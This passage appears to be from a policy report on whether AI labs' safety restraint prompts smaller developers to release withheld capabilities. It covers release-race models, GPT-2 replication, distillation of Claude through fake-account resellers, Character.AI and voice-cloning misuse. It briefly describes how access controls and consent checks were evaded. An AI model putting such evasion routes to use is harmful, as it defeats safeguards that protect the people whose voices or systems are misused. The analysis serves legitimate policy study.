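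With perfect testing, the firms' decisions depend on the expected loss from releasing alone in the first period, here $10 million, and the expected gain from getting ahead. That gain is the chance that both technologies are safe, here 45%, multiplied by the value of the first mover's extra market share. If the first mover takes 80% of the market, it has 30 points more than an even split, worth $30 million, so the expected gain is $13.5 million. Both firms release if the gain exceeds the loss, as it does here. If the gain is smaller than the loss but more than half of it, fear of missing out can still lead both to release.

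Correlated risks make a race more likely. If the two risks in the example were independent, both technologies would be safe only about 20% of the time, so the gain from getting ahead at 80% would fall to about $6.1 million, and both firms might wait. When developers use the same methods, a firm with a safe technology can expect its rival to have one too, so a head start is worth more.

Choi and colleagues assume that a firm with half the market pays half the damages. This fits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but fits a tool for making weapons less well, because a single user could do enormous damage with either firm's version. If each firm had to pay the full $100 million, releasing together at 80% would leave each with an expected loss of $10 million, so one firm would release and the other would wait.

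#### Waiting to learn from a rival

A rival's release can also be a reason to hold back. Suppose testing catches only 70% of unsafe technologies, and the first mover would keep 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each now expects only $8.5 million, because it might release an unsafe technology that passed its tests. Releasing alone still brings in $17 million, so if one firm waits, the other should release. But once one firm has released, the other earns more by waiting ($18 million) than by releasing too ($17.5 million), because it can see whether the technology is safe before deciding to enter.

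If the chance that the technology is unsafe rises to 60%, each firm prefers to let the other go first, so neither releases early. Their combined profit is then $9.4 million, compared with $20 million if one of them had released early. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", though it is not necessarily a loss to the public. If an unsafe technology would do enough harm to other people, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

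As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from firms releasing it too early to firms waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, competition makes no difference because no firm would release early anyway. Choi and colleagues put that threshold at about 73%, assuming the two periods have equal weight and damages equal one period's profit.

A firm undercuts its rival only if it releases because the rival is holding back. In the model, this never happens with perfect testing, because any firm that would release while its rival waited would also release if its rival did. It can happen only when testing is imperfect and the risks are closely correlated, as in the example with the 70% test, where each firm releases if the other waits and waits if the other releases. According to Hill, Facebook was in the waiting firm's position on face recognition.

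#### If one firm has less to lose

Because the two firms are identical, the model can't predict which of them will release. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real AI companies differ in their approach to safety, and mention Anthropic as an example. Differences in size matter more to whether one company releases what another has withheld.

In the earlier case with perfect testing and a 60% share for the first mover, both firms waited. Now suppose that one firm owns only $20 million and can't pay more than that in damages. It expects $61 million from releasing first and $22.5 million from waiting, so it releases, while the large firm still does slightly better by waiting. The small firm would also have released if the large one had, because it would then have expected $34 million from releasing and $18 million from waiting. The large firm's restraint raised the small firm's expected profit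 from $34 million to $61 million but didn't change its decision, although outsiders would take this pattern for undercutting. A startup could therefore benefit from a large lab's caution, and tell its investors so, even though it would have released anyway.

A startup's small size could also give it reasons to wait. If it released first, it might not keep 60% of the market once a company with a billion users entered, in which case it would have less to gain from hurrying. It might also have less money for testing, so it would benefit more from watching another company's release.

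Unequal size also weakens liability as a remedy. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm without rivals makes the socially best choice if it has to pay the harm divided by one plus the consumer benefit per dollar of profit. For example, if consumers gain a dollar for every dollar the firm makes in profit, it should pay half the harm. A court could not collect that from a firm that doesn't have the money. Even if both firms could pay, each might release early to get ahead of the other, so Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to restrict early release directly.

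### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with a trade-off between speed and safety. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to represent a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and immediately earned it 1 point against a Safe opponent or 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned it 2.4 or 2 points, respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

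Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their behavior. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10% after the first participants behaved differently from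 what their model predicted, and this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That choice was not obviously a mistake, because at a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe had a slightly higher expected payoff than two who always chose Safe.

#### Responding to the opponent

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was about 0.61, so an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a player at an average position in the race who had chosen Safe in the previous round. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe, the chance would be 65% after the opponent chose Unsafe.

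That result is tentative. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the coefficient was 0.28 and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may have contained two players who were both inclined to choose Unsafe, so they only appeared to copy each other.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, falling behind, is weaker still. In a simple regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was not significant at the usual level. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead made Unsafe less likely, but this was only just significant. The same regression implies that if a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Position is also hard to separate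 from earlier behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies, including some that copy the opponent's last move, spread if they earn more. The model reproduced the broad differences between the groups. But they chose the strategies after seeing the results and fitted the model to the same data, so it is an explanation of their findings, not a separate test of them.

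Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't measure what the presence of a rival adds. The researchers say this and warn against reading the associations as causal. The main pattern, however, points away from undercutting, because participants tended to choose Unsafe less often after their opponent chose Safe. A player trying to take advantage of a cautious opponent would choose it more often.

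### Applying the results to firms

The models are most useful for identifying what to look for in a real case. A race to the bottom is plausible if a firm believed it would permanently lose much of the market by waiting, and internal forecasts or investor presentations might show this belief. It is less plausible if customers could easily switch to a better product later. Neither model includes measured values for AI firms, so we can't use either to estimate how often such races happen.

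The experiment is weaker evidence about companies. Participants played for a few pounds, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game. A company's lawyers and directors might stop a rash decision, though its investors might demand one. If an AI product harms the public, the victims may bear most of the harm, whereas in the experiment the winner bore all of the loss. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do well by deliberately staying slightly behind, because the loser faced no setback, but few startups would try to lose a race for that reason.

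The models and the experiment give some reason to expect that one firm's release makes a rival's release more likely, but only limited reason to expect that one firm's restraint has the same effect. Udio and Tesla fit this pattern, since the rivals that seem to have influenced them were firms releasing similar products, not Google.

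## How withheld capabilities reach smaller developers

In the models of competition above, every firm starts with the capability. A real startup has to acquire it, and a lab that withholds a model is counting on that taking time. A smaller developer can rebuild the system from published research, train its own model on the stronger model's answers, or draw on the knowledge of founders who worked on the original. Which of these is possible depends on what the large lab has withheld.

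### Rebuilding GPT-2

To rebuild a system, a developer needs a description of how it works, suitable training data, enough computing power and people who can get the software running. OpenAI itself supplied the description of GPT-2 in a technical paper published on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and had been trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse.

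OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
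| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers and watched online forums for signs of misuse. The researchers signed legal agreements not to pass the model on, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

#### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try to rebuild the full model. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, according to quotations in the forum post *The hacker learns to trust*. Google provided the computing power for training, the expensive part, through a free programme for researchers. Leahy announced that he would release his model on 1 July 2019 and invited people to talk him out of it.

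An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change Leahy's mind about releasing his model. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, then persuaded him that the decision mattered beyond GPT-2, because someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then developers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy decided not to release the model, and warned that penalising people for raising such concerns would lead to "a race to the bottom".

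Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. Such models are usually measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* reports that, on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed small differences in his training setup. A commenter on the forum post argued, fairly, that withholding such a weak model was only symbolic, but Leahy thought the faults were easy to fix and that the model could have given someone else a head start.

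#### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. They had no experience with language models, so they adapted the published code of Grover, a similar system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, as OpenAI had. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in rented computing power, though Google again provided it free. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

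They released it in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI's half-size version and more than two months before the full one. They wanted other researchers to be able to build on it. They also argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that two beginners had shown it was not. They considered large models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so they thought releasing one would help defenders.

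The dataset stayed in use longer than the model. In 2023 it still had nearly 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Anyone who wanted to train a similar model no longer had to build a dataset first.

#### Why the delay lasted six months

According to OpenAI's six-month review, by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. So at least part of the delay came from restraint among people who already had the capability. Once Gokaslan and Cohen published their model, the others' restraint no longer kept such a model from the public, an example of what Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse.

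These startups mostly followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which makes tools for language models, released a chatbot demonstration but chose not to release its large GPT-2 model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a version of its text generator that was no larger than the models already public. AI21 may have had commercial reasons for withholding a better version, so this isn't proof of caution. Still, both were young companies, and neither took the opportunity created by a famous competitor staying out of the market.

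#### Misuse and the verdict on GPT-2

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions that produced propaganda for four extremist ideologies. But the last stage of the release seemed to add little to that risk. OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version.

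Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals. The lack of visible misuse also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary. OpenGPT-2, a comparable model, had been public for over two months without obvious harm, which is a small piece of evidence that the delay was unnecessary. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended staged release on similar grounds, telling MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them.

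The GPT-2 case passes the first three tests for undercutting if we count two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, as a smaller developer. OpenAI withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse, although many critics called this a publicity stunt. The students' copy, OpenGPT-2, was comparable. The case fails the test of rivalry because the students had no product to sell and published their work to help researchers and make a point. OpenAI's caution did cause the release in one sense, since the students set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it. Withholding a model can therefore provoke a release even without competition for customers.

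### GPT-3 and the cost of computing power

OpenAI never released the parameters of its next model, GPT-3, which it described in a paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Customers used it through OpenAI's API, and at first had to join a waitlist. OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the parameters: the income would pay for research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off people who misused it. Only the last reason concerns safety, so safety was only part of OpenAI's stated motive.

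| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone could download it |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Anyone could sign up to use it online |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers could download it |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted its licence could download it |

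A full-size copy of GPT-2 became available for download after six months, but a model as large as GPT-3 took about two years. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that access to computing power was the main obstacle for developers trying to match GPT-3, followed by the skill needed to train such a large model. Published research gave them much of the method. Two students could borrow $50,000 worth of computing power to copy GPT-2, but training a model like GPT-3 cost millions of dollars.

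This obstacle largely determined who the imitators were. EleutherAI was a volunteer collective that Leahy helped found in 2020, a year after he withheld his copy of GPT-2. Its GPT-J was about one-thirtieth the size of GPT-3 and comparable only to a smaller version that OpenAI also offered. Meta, which was much larger than OpenAI, also restricted access to its biggest model. BigScience was a consortium of about a thousand researchers who trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face coordinated the project and stood to benefit because its business relied on people sharing models, but BLOOM was mainly publicly funded research.

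AI21 Labs is the exception. The startup's commercial model, Jurassic-1, was as large as GPT-3, and anyone could sign up to use it while OpenAI still had a waitlist. This is best classed as parallel development, although it looks like undercutting from outside. AI21 had been building text generators since at least 2019, and it ran Jurassic-1 behind its own interface, where it could stop misuse. It would probably have launched the model even if OpenAI had admitted everyone from the start, though it might then have had a harder time finding customers. Evidence that AI21 brought the launch forward because of the waitlist would be a reason to reconsider.

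### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation can let a smaller developer skip much of the research that went into a stronger model. The developer writes many prompts in the area it cares about, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It discards the bad answers, which is fairly easy in mathematics and programming because software can check them. It then trains its own model to reproduce the rest.

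The model being trained assigns a probability, p, to each word in the stronger model's saved answers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total of −log p over all the words. A word with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total. If training raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only 0.1. The stronger model can also score the weaker model's own answers, so that the weaker model learns to write more like the high-scoring ones.

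Collecting the answers can be cheap. If a stronger model costs $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and an average answer is 2,000 tokens long, ten million answers would cost $300,000, not counting the prompts. Far fewer answers can be enough. In 2023, Stanford researchers made a passable assistant, Alpaca, from 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate.

The developer still needs a good model to start with. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the resulting models highly, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the collected answers did not cover. The researchers concluded that building a better starting model would help more than imitation.

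#### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies got around this restriction by using resellers with networks of fake accounts, and together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

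Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted help with programming and with tasks in which a model uses other software. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would be useful for training a model to reason.

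Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that details of Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because the evidence is in Anthropic's private records. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had addressed earlier suspicions in 2025, when its paper on the reasoning model R1 appeared in *Nature*. The company said it had not deliberately used OpenAI's answers to train the underlying model, but that the web pages in its training data contained some.

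#### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claimed that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they took from American models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the company supports American limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and Chinese progress might otherwise suggest those limits are failing.

DeepSeek's research suggests that distillation can be powerful. For the original R1 paper, the company's researchers trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that they trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

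By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have contributed a great deal. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used in its own experiment, so they seem unlikely to explain most of its progress, unless Anthropic detected only a small part of the traffic. But the number of exchanges is a crude measure, since a few thousand well-chosen examples can improve a model more than a million repetitive ones. Measuring the contribution properly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies could do that.

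#### What distillation can't copy

Distilling a model requires querying it, so a lab that releases nothing is safe from distillation, and one that admits only vetted users is fairly safe if the vetting works. Removing a capability from a public model should also help, because a developer can learn nothing useful from the model's refusals.

Kimi K3 offers some evidence that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may not pass on capabilities that the larger lab blocks. Moonshot released K3 in 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. British and American government testers found K3 much weaker than leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 32.2% on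 the test, compared with an average of 76.2% for the American models, and never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about attacking software.

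This is plausible, but K3 could be a weaker model in a difficult field. The protection is also incomplete. According to the newsletter *The Zero-Day Monster*, Anthropic said the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, without special training in security. If so, a rival that copies the programming skills could also get some of the hacking skills. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

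The February accusations do not describe undercutting, because Anthropic was already selling the capabilities that it says the three companies copied, except in China and to Chinese-owned companies. That restriction does withhold capabilities for a security reason, and the companies were certainly competing with Anthropic. But they would have had at least as much reason to distil Claude if Anthropic had sold it to them, and distilling it would have been easier. A better test case would be a developer that used distillation to offer something Anthropic refused to sell to anyone.

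### Departing staff and Character.AI

People who leave a lab take knowledge that its papers omit, such as which experiments failed, but they can't lawfully take its code or models. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over files that a departing engineer had allegedly copied, and Uber settled by giving Waymo an equity stake. California law still prevents most employers from stopping staff who want to join or start a competitor. Those who start a company then mainly need money for computing power, which investors often provide to people with a strong record.

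Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas worked on a Google chatbot called Meena, which became LaMDA. They wanted to make it available to the public, but Google's executives refused, saying that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023. In its 2022 paper on LaMDA, Google also warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that others could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them.

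Google was also concerned about its reputation. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, told employees that the company had to move more cautiously than a small startup because it had more "reputational risk". In the release rule, this risk is part of R, the damage to a firm's other business. Google's concern about its reputation came from a worry about what the chatbot might tell people, so Google largely passes the test of motive.

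Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to characters that they or other people had invented, and in the United States they could join at 13. Shazeer later said he left because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He also told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to build something that could help millions of people, including lonely people.

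#### Harms, limits and the return to Google

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots had drawn him into sexual conversations and that he had become emotionally dependent on it. Other families brought similar suits, one of which alleged that a chatbot had told a teenager it could understand why children would kill parents who limited their screen time. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, before any court had decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

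Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This brought the company closer to Google's original caution, but only after three years of public use and several lawsuits.

By then Google had rehired Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, along with some of their researchers. The August 2024 deal also gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, and the *Wall Street Journal* put the price at $2.7 billion. Google had avoided releasing the chatbot itself, but it was still a defendant in the lawsuits. Other researchers at cautious labs could reasonably conclude from the deal that leaving to release a product pays well.

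#### Did Google's refusal lead to Character.AI?

Character.AI comes closer to undercutting than any case so far. Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, and withheld it largely for safety reasons, and Character.AI then released a comparable one. Its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, left Google after it refused to release LaMDA, citing safety, whereas reports on Udio attributed its founders' frustration to bureaucracy. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, Shazeer and De Freitas would have had much less reason to leave.

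There are still two reasons for doubt. Researchers of Shazeer's standing had other reasons to start companies, and all eight people who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google. The founders also weren't responding to pressure from a competitor. They wanted to release a particular product, and Google's refusal left them a market for it. Character.AI passes the test of rivalry only if taking that opportunity counts, which seems reasonable because they raised money from investors to build a business that Google had declined to build. Even so, Google's restraint probably affected who released the first popular chatbot more than whether anyone did, since ChatGPT appeared only two months after Character.AI opened.

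#### Ideogram

Ideogram followed a similar path with less effect. Google described its image generator Imagen in May 2022 but did not release it, citing possible misuse and harmful stereotypes in the training data. Several of the researchers behind Imagen left, perhaps partly because of this decision, and founded Ideogram in Toronto. The company launched its own image generator in August 2023 with $16.5 million from investors. Google had withheld a comparable system for safety reasons, so Ideogram passes the first three tests. But Google's decision had not kept image generators from the public. By the time Ideogram launched, people had been able to download Stable Diffusion for a year and Midjourney was already popular, so Ideogram sought to stand out by putting legible text in its images.

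## Voice cloning and software agents: products sold while larger labs ran limited trials

Ideogram entered a market that other companies had already opened, but ElevenLabs was early in its own. The startup sells voice cloning, which produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. It let the public clone voices before Meta or OpenAI had announced that they could. Something similar happened in 2025 and 2026 with agents, programs in which a language model operates a browser or a whole computer for its user. Smaller developers offered agents widely while Anthropic was still testing its browser agent with 1,000 customers.

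### What Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI held back

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes VALL-E, Microsoft's voice-cloning system. VALL-E handles speech much as a language model handles text, using a compression program that turns recordings into strings of codes. Given a sentence and about three seconds of someone's voice, it predicts the codes for that person reading the sentence. The generated speech keeps the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room. In *VALL-E 2* (2024), Microsoft's researchers claimed that an improved version had reached human parity, meaning its speech scored as well as real recordings on standard tests. Microsoft released neither model, and its researchers warned in both papers that people could use the technology to impersonate someone or fool systems that identify people by voice.

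Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023, according to gHacks' *Meta Voicebox is ready, but not available to use*. The Stack reported that Voicebox needed only a two-second audio sample and outperformed VALL-E. Meta told The Independent that it was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse". That reason is easier to believe because withholding a model was unusual for Meta, which had shared its Llama language models with researchers a few months earlier and often spoke up for open development.

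The evidence about motive is better still for OpenAI. Its Voice Engine copies a voice from a 15-second sample. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) dates the first version to late 2022. OpenAI used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023. That November it began selling developers six preset voices, for which it had hired professional actors, but customers could not add their own. OpenAI was therefore already earning money from a working product and withheld only the dangerous part, the ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice.

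OpenAI announced its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. It said it would not release the tool widely because of the potential for misuse, especially in an election year. A few partners had been testing it since late 2023. They had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the tool. One partner, the video company HeyGen, used it to translate its customers' videos. Doctors used it to restore a young patient's voice from a video she had recorded for a school project.

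| Date | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI | Develops Voice Engine without announcing it |
| Early January 2023 | Microsoft | Publishes the VALL-E paper but not the model |
| 23 January 2023 | ElevenLabs | Opens its test version to the public |
| 16 June 2023 | Meta | Announces Voicebox but doesn't release it |
| 29 March 2024 | OpenAI | Announces Voice Engine's cloning feature, for selected partners only |
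| June 2024 | Microsoft | Publishes the VALL-E 2 paper but not the model |
| 25 August 2025 | Microsoft | Releases another speech model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download |

### ElevenLabs as parallel development

On 23 January 2023, ElevenLabs announced its test version and $2 million in funding, according to Dupré's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. The VALL-E paper had come out less than three weeks earlier, which was too little time to build a product and raise money for it. ElevenLabs also could not have been reacting to Voicebox or Voice Engine, which were not yet public.

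Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the software company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs, Vice reported. They have said the idea came from the flat, single-voice dubbing of foreign films in Poland, where they grew up. They didn't need a large lab's secret research either, because *Neural voice cloning with a few samples*, which *VALL-E 2* cites, came out in 2018. Compared with Microsoft, ElevenLabs passes the first three tests for undercutting but fails the test of rivalry.

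The large labs' restraint may still have made ElevenLabs richer. Investors valued the company at $1.1 billion in January 2024, and its customers had generated more than 100 years of audio in twelve months (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account*). Some of those customers might have gone to OpenAI if it had sold cloning. In the earlier example of two firms with unequal assets, the large firm's restraint also increased the small firm's profit without changing the small firm's decision.

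### Misuse and the safeguards that followed

Within a week, on 29 January 2023, users of the web forum 4chan posted clips imitating celebrities' voices, including one of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Vice found signs that they had used ElevenLabs, which let people sign up quickly and clone a voice from about a minute of clean audio. The company admitted to "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

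ElevenLabs considered checking customers' identity documents or reviewing every cloning request by hand, but the measures it announced on 1 February were cheaper. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) reported that the company would stop free users from creating custom voices, offer a tool for detecting artificial speech and ban accounts that produced harmful content. Customers now had to pay to clone a voice, which left a payment record, but they did not have to prove who they were or that the voice was theirs.

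#### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice urged voters to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the calls, according to the FCC (2024), the American telecommunications regulator. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024) reported that he was accused of hiring a magician to help.

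Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the voice to ElevenLabs by cutting the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces and comparing them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. When journalists ran the recording of the call through ElevenLabs' own detection tool, the result was a 2% chance that the speech came from ElevenLabs. The figure was 84% after Pindrop had cleaned up the audio. The tool worked well only on original files, as Murphy and colleagues explained, and a victim of a fraudulent phone call never has the original file.

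ElevenLabs suspended the account. Until then it had allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, and in February it changed its policy on impersonating public figures, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. At the time of the call, five of its 40 employees moderated content.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had sought, according to The Record's *Telecom company hit with $1 million penalty over AI-generated fake Biden robocalls*. Neither fine fell on ElevenLabs, so the release rule's cap on what a small firm can lose hardly mattered here. A developer of any size has little reason to fear liability if authorities pursue only the person who misused its product and the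 company that carried the call.

#### Six products in 2025

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. Consumer Reports concluded that ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four companies only required the investigators to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to use the voice.

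Resemble AI required a live recording, but the investigators got past this by playing an old one aloud from a computer. Descript asked the speaker to read a consent statement. NBC Miami called this "somewhat effective", because someone faking consent would first need to clone the voice with another service, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) described it as easy to bypass. Both can be right. Four other services would have supplied the fake statement, so even a careful company's check works only if its competitors have effective checks too.

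Consumer Reports tested how easily someone could clone a voice without permission. It did not measure how often people did so or how much damage they caused, and it tested no products from large labs. But the result shows that competition among startups had not produced strong safeguards in the two years since the 4chan clips.

### Microsoft's failed release

Microsoft then released a voice model less carefully than ElevenLabs had. VibeVoice, published on 25 August 2025, could generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers and imitate voices that the user supplied. Anyone could download and run it. The model added a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that the audio was artificial, and Microsoft's terms forbade impersonation. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* presented it as an answer to Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into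 podcasts, so the rival was another large firm.

Eleven days later, Microsoft removed the VibeVoice code. In *VibeVoice* (2025), the company said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no details. By then users had made copies. In 2026, a copy of the larger version was still online with Microsoft's safety notes, and Microsoft's own page still linked to the smaller version. ElevenLabs could suspend the customer behind the Biden clip, but Microsoft had no accounts to close for people who had downloaded VibeVoice.

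In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller speech model with a fixed set of voices, citing the danger of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its team (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft had refused to release VALL-E 2 just 14 months before it released VibeVoice, so it is hard to divide this market into cautious large firms and reckless small ones.

### Voice cloning from large labs in 2026

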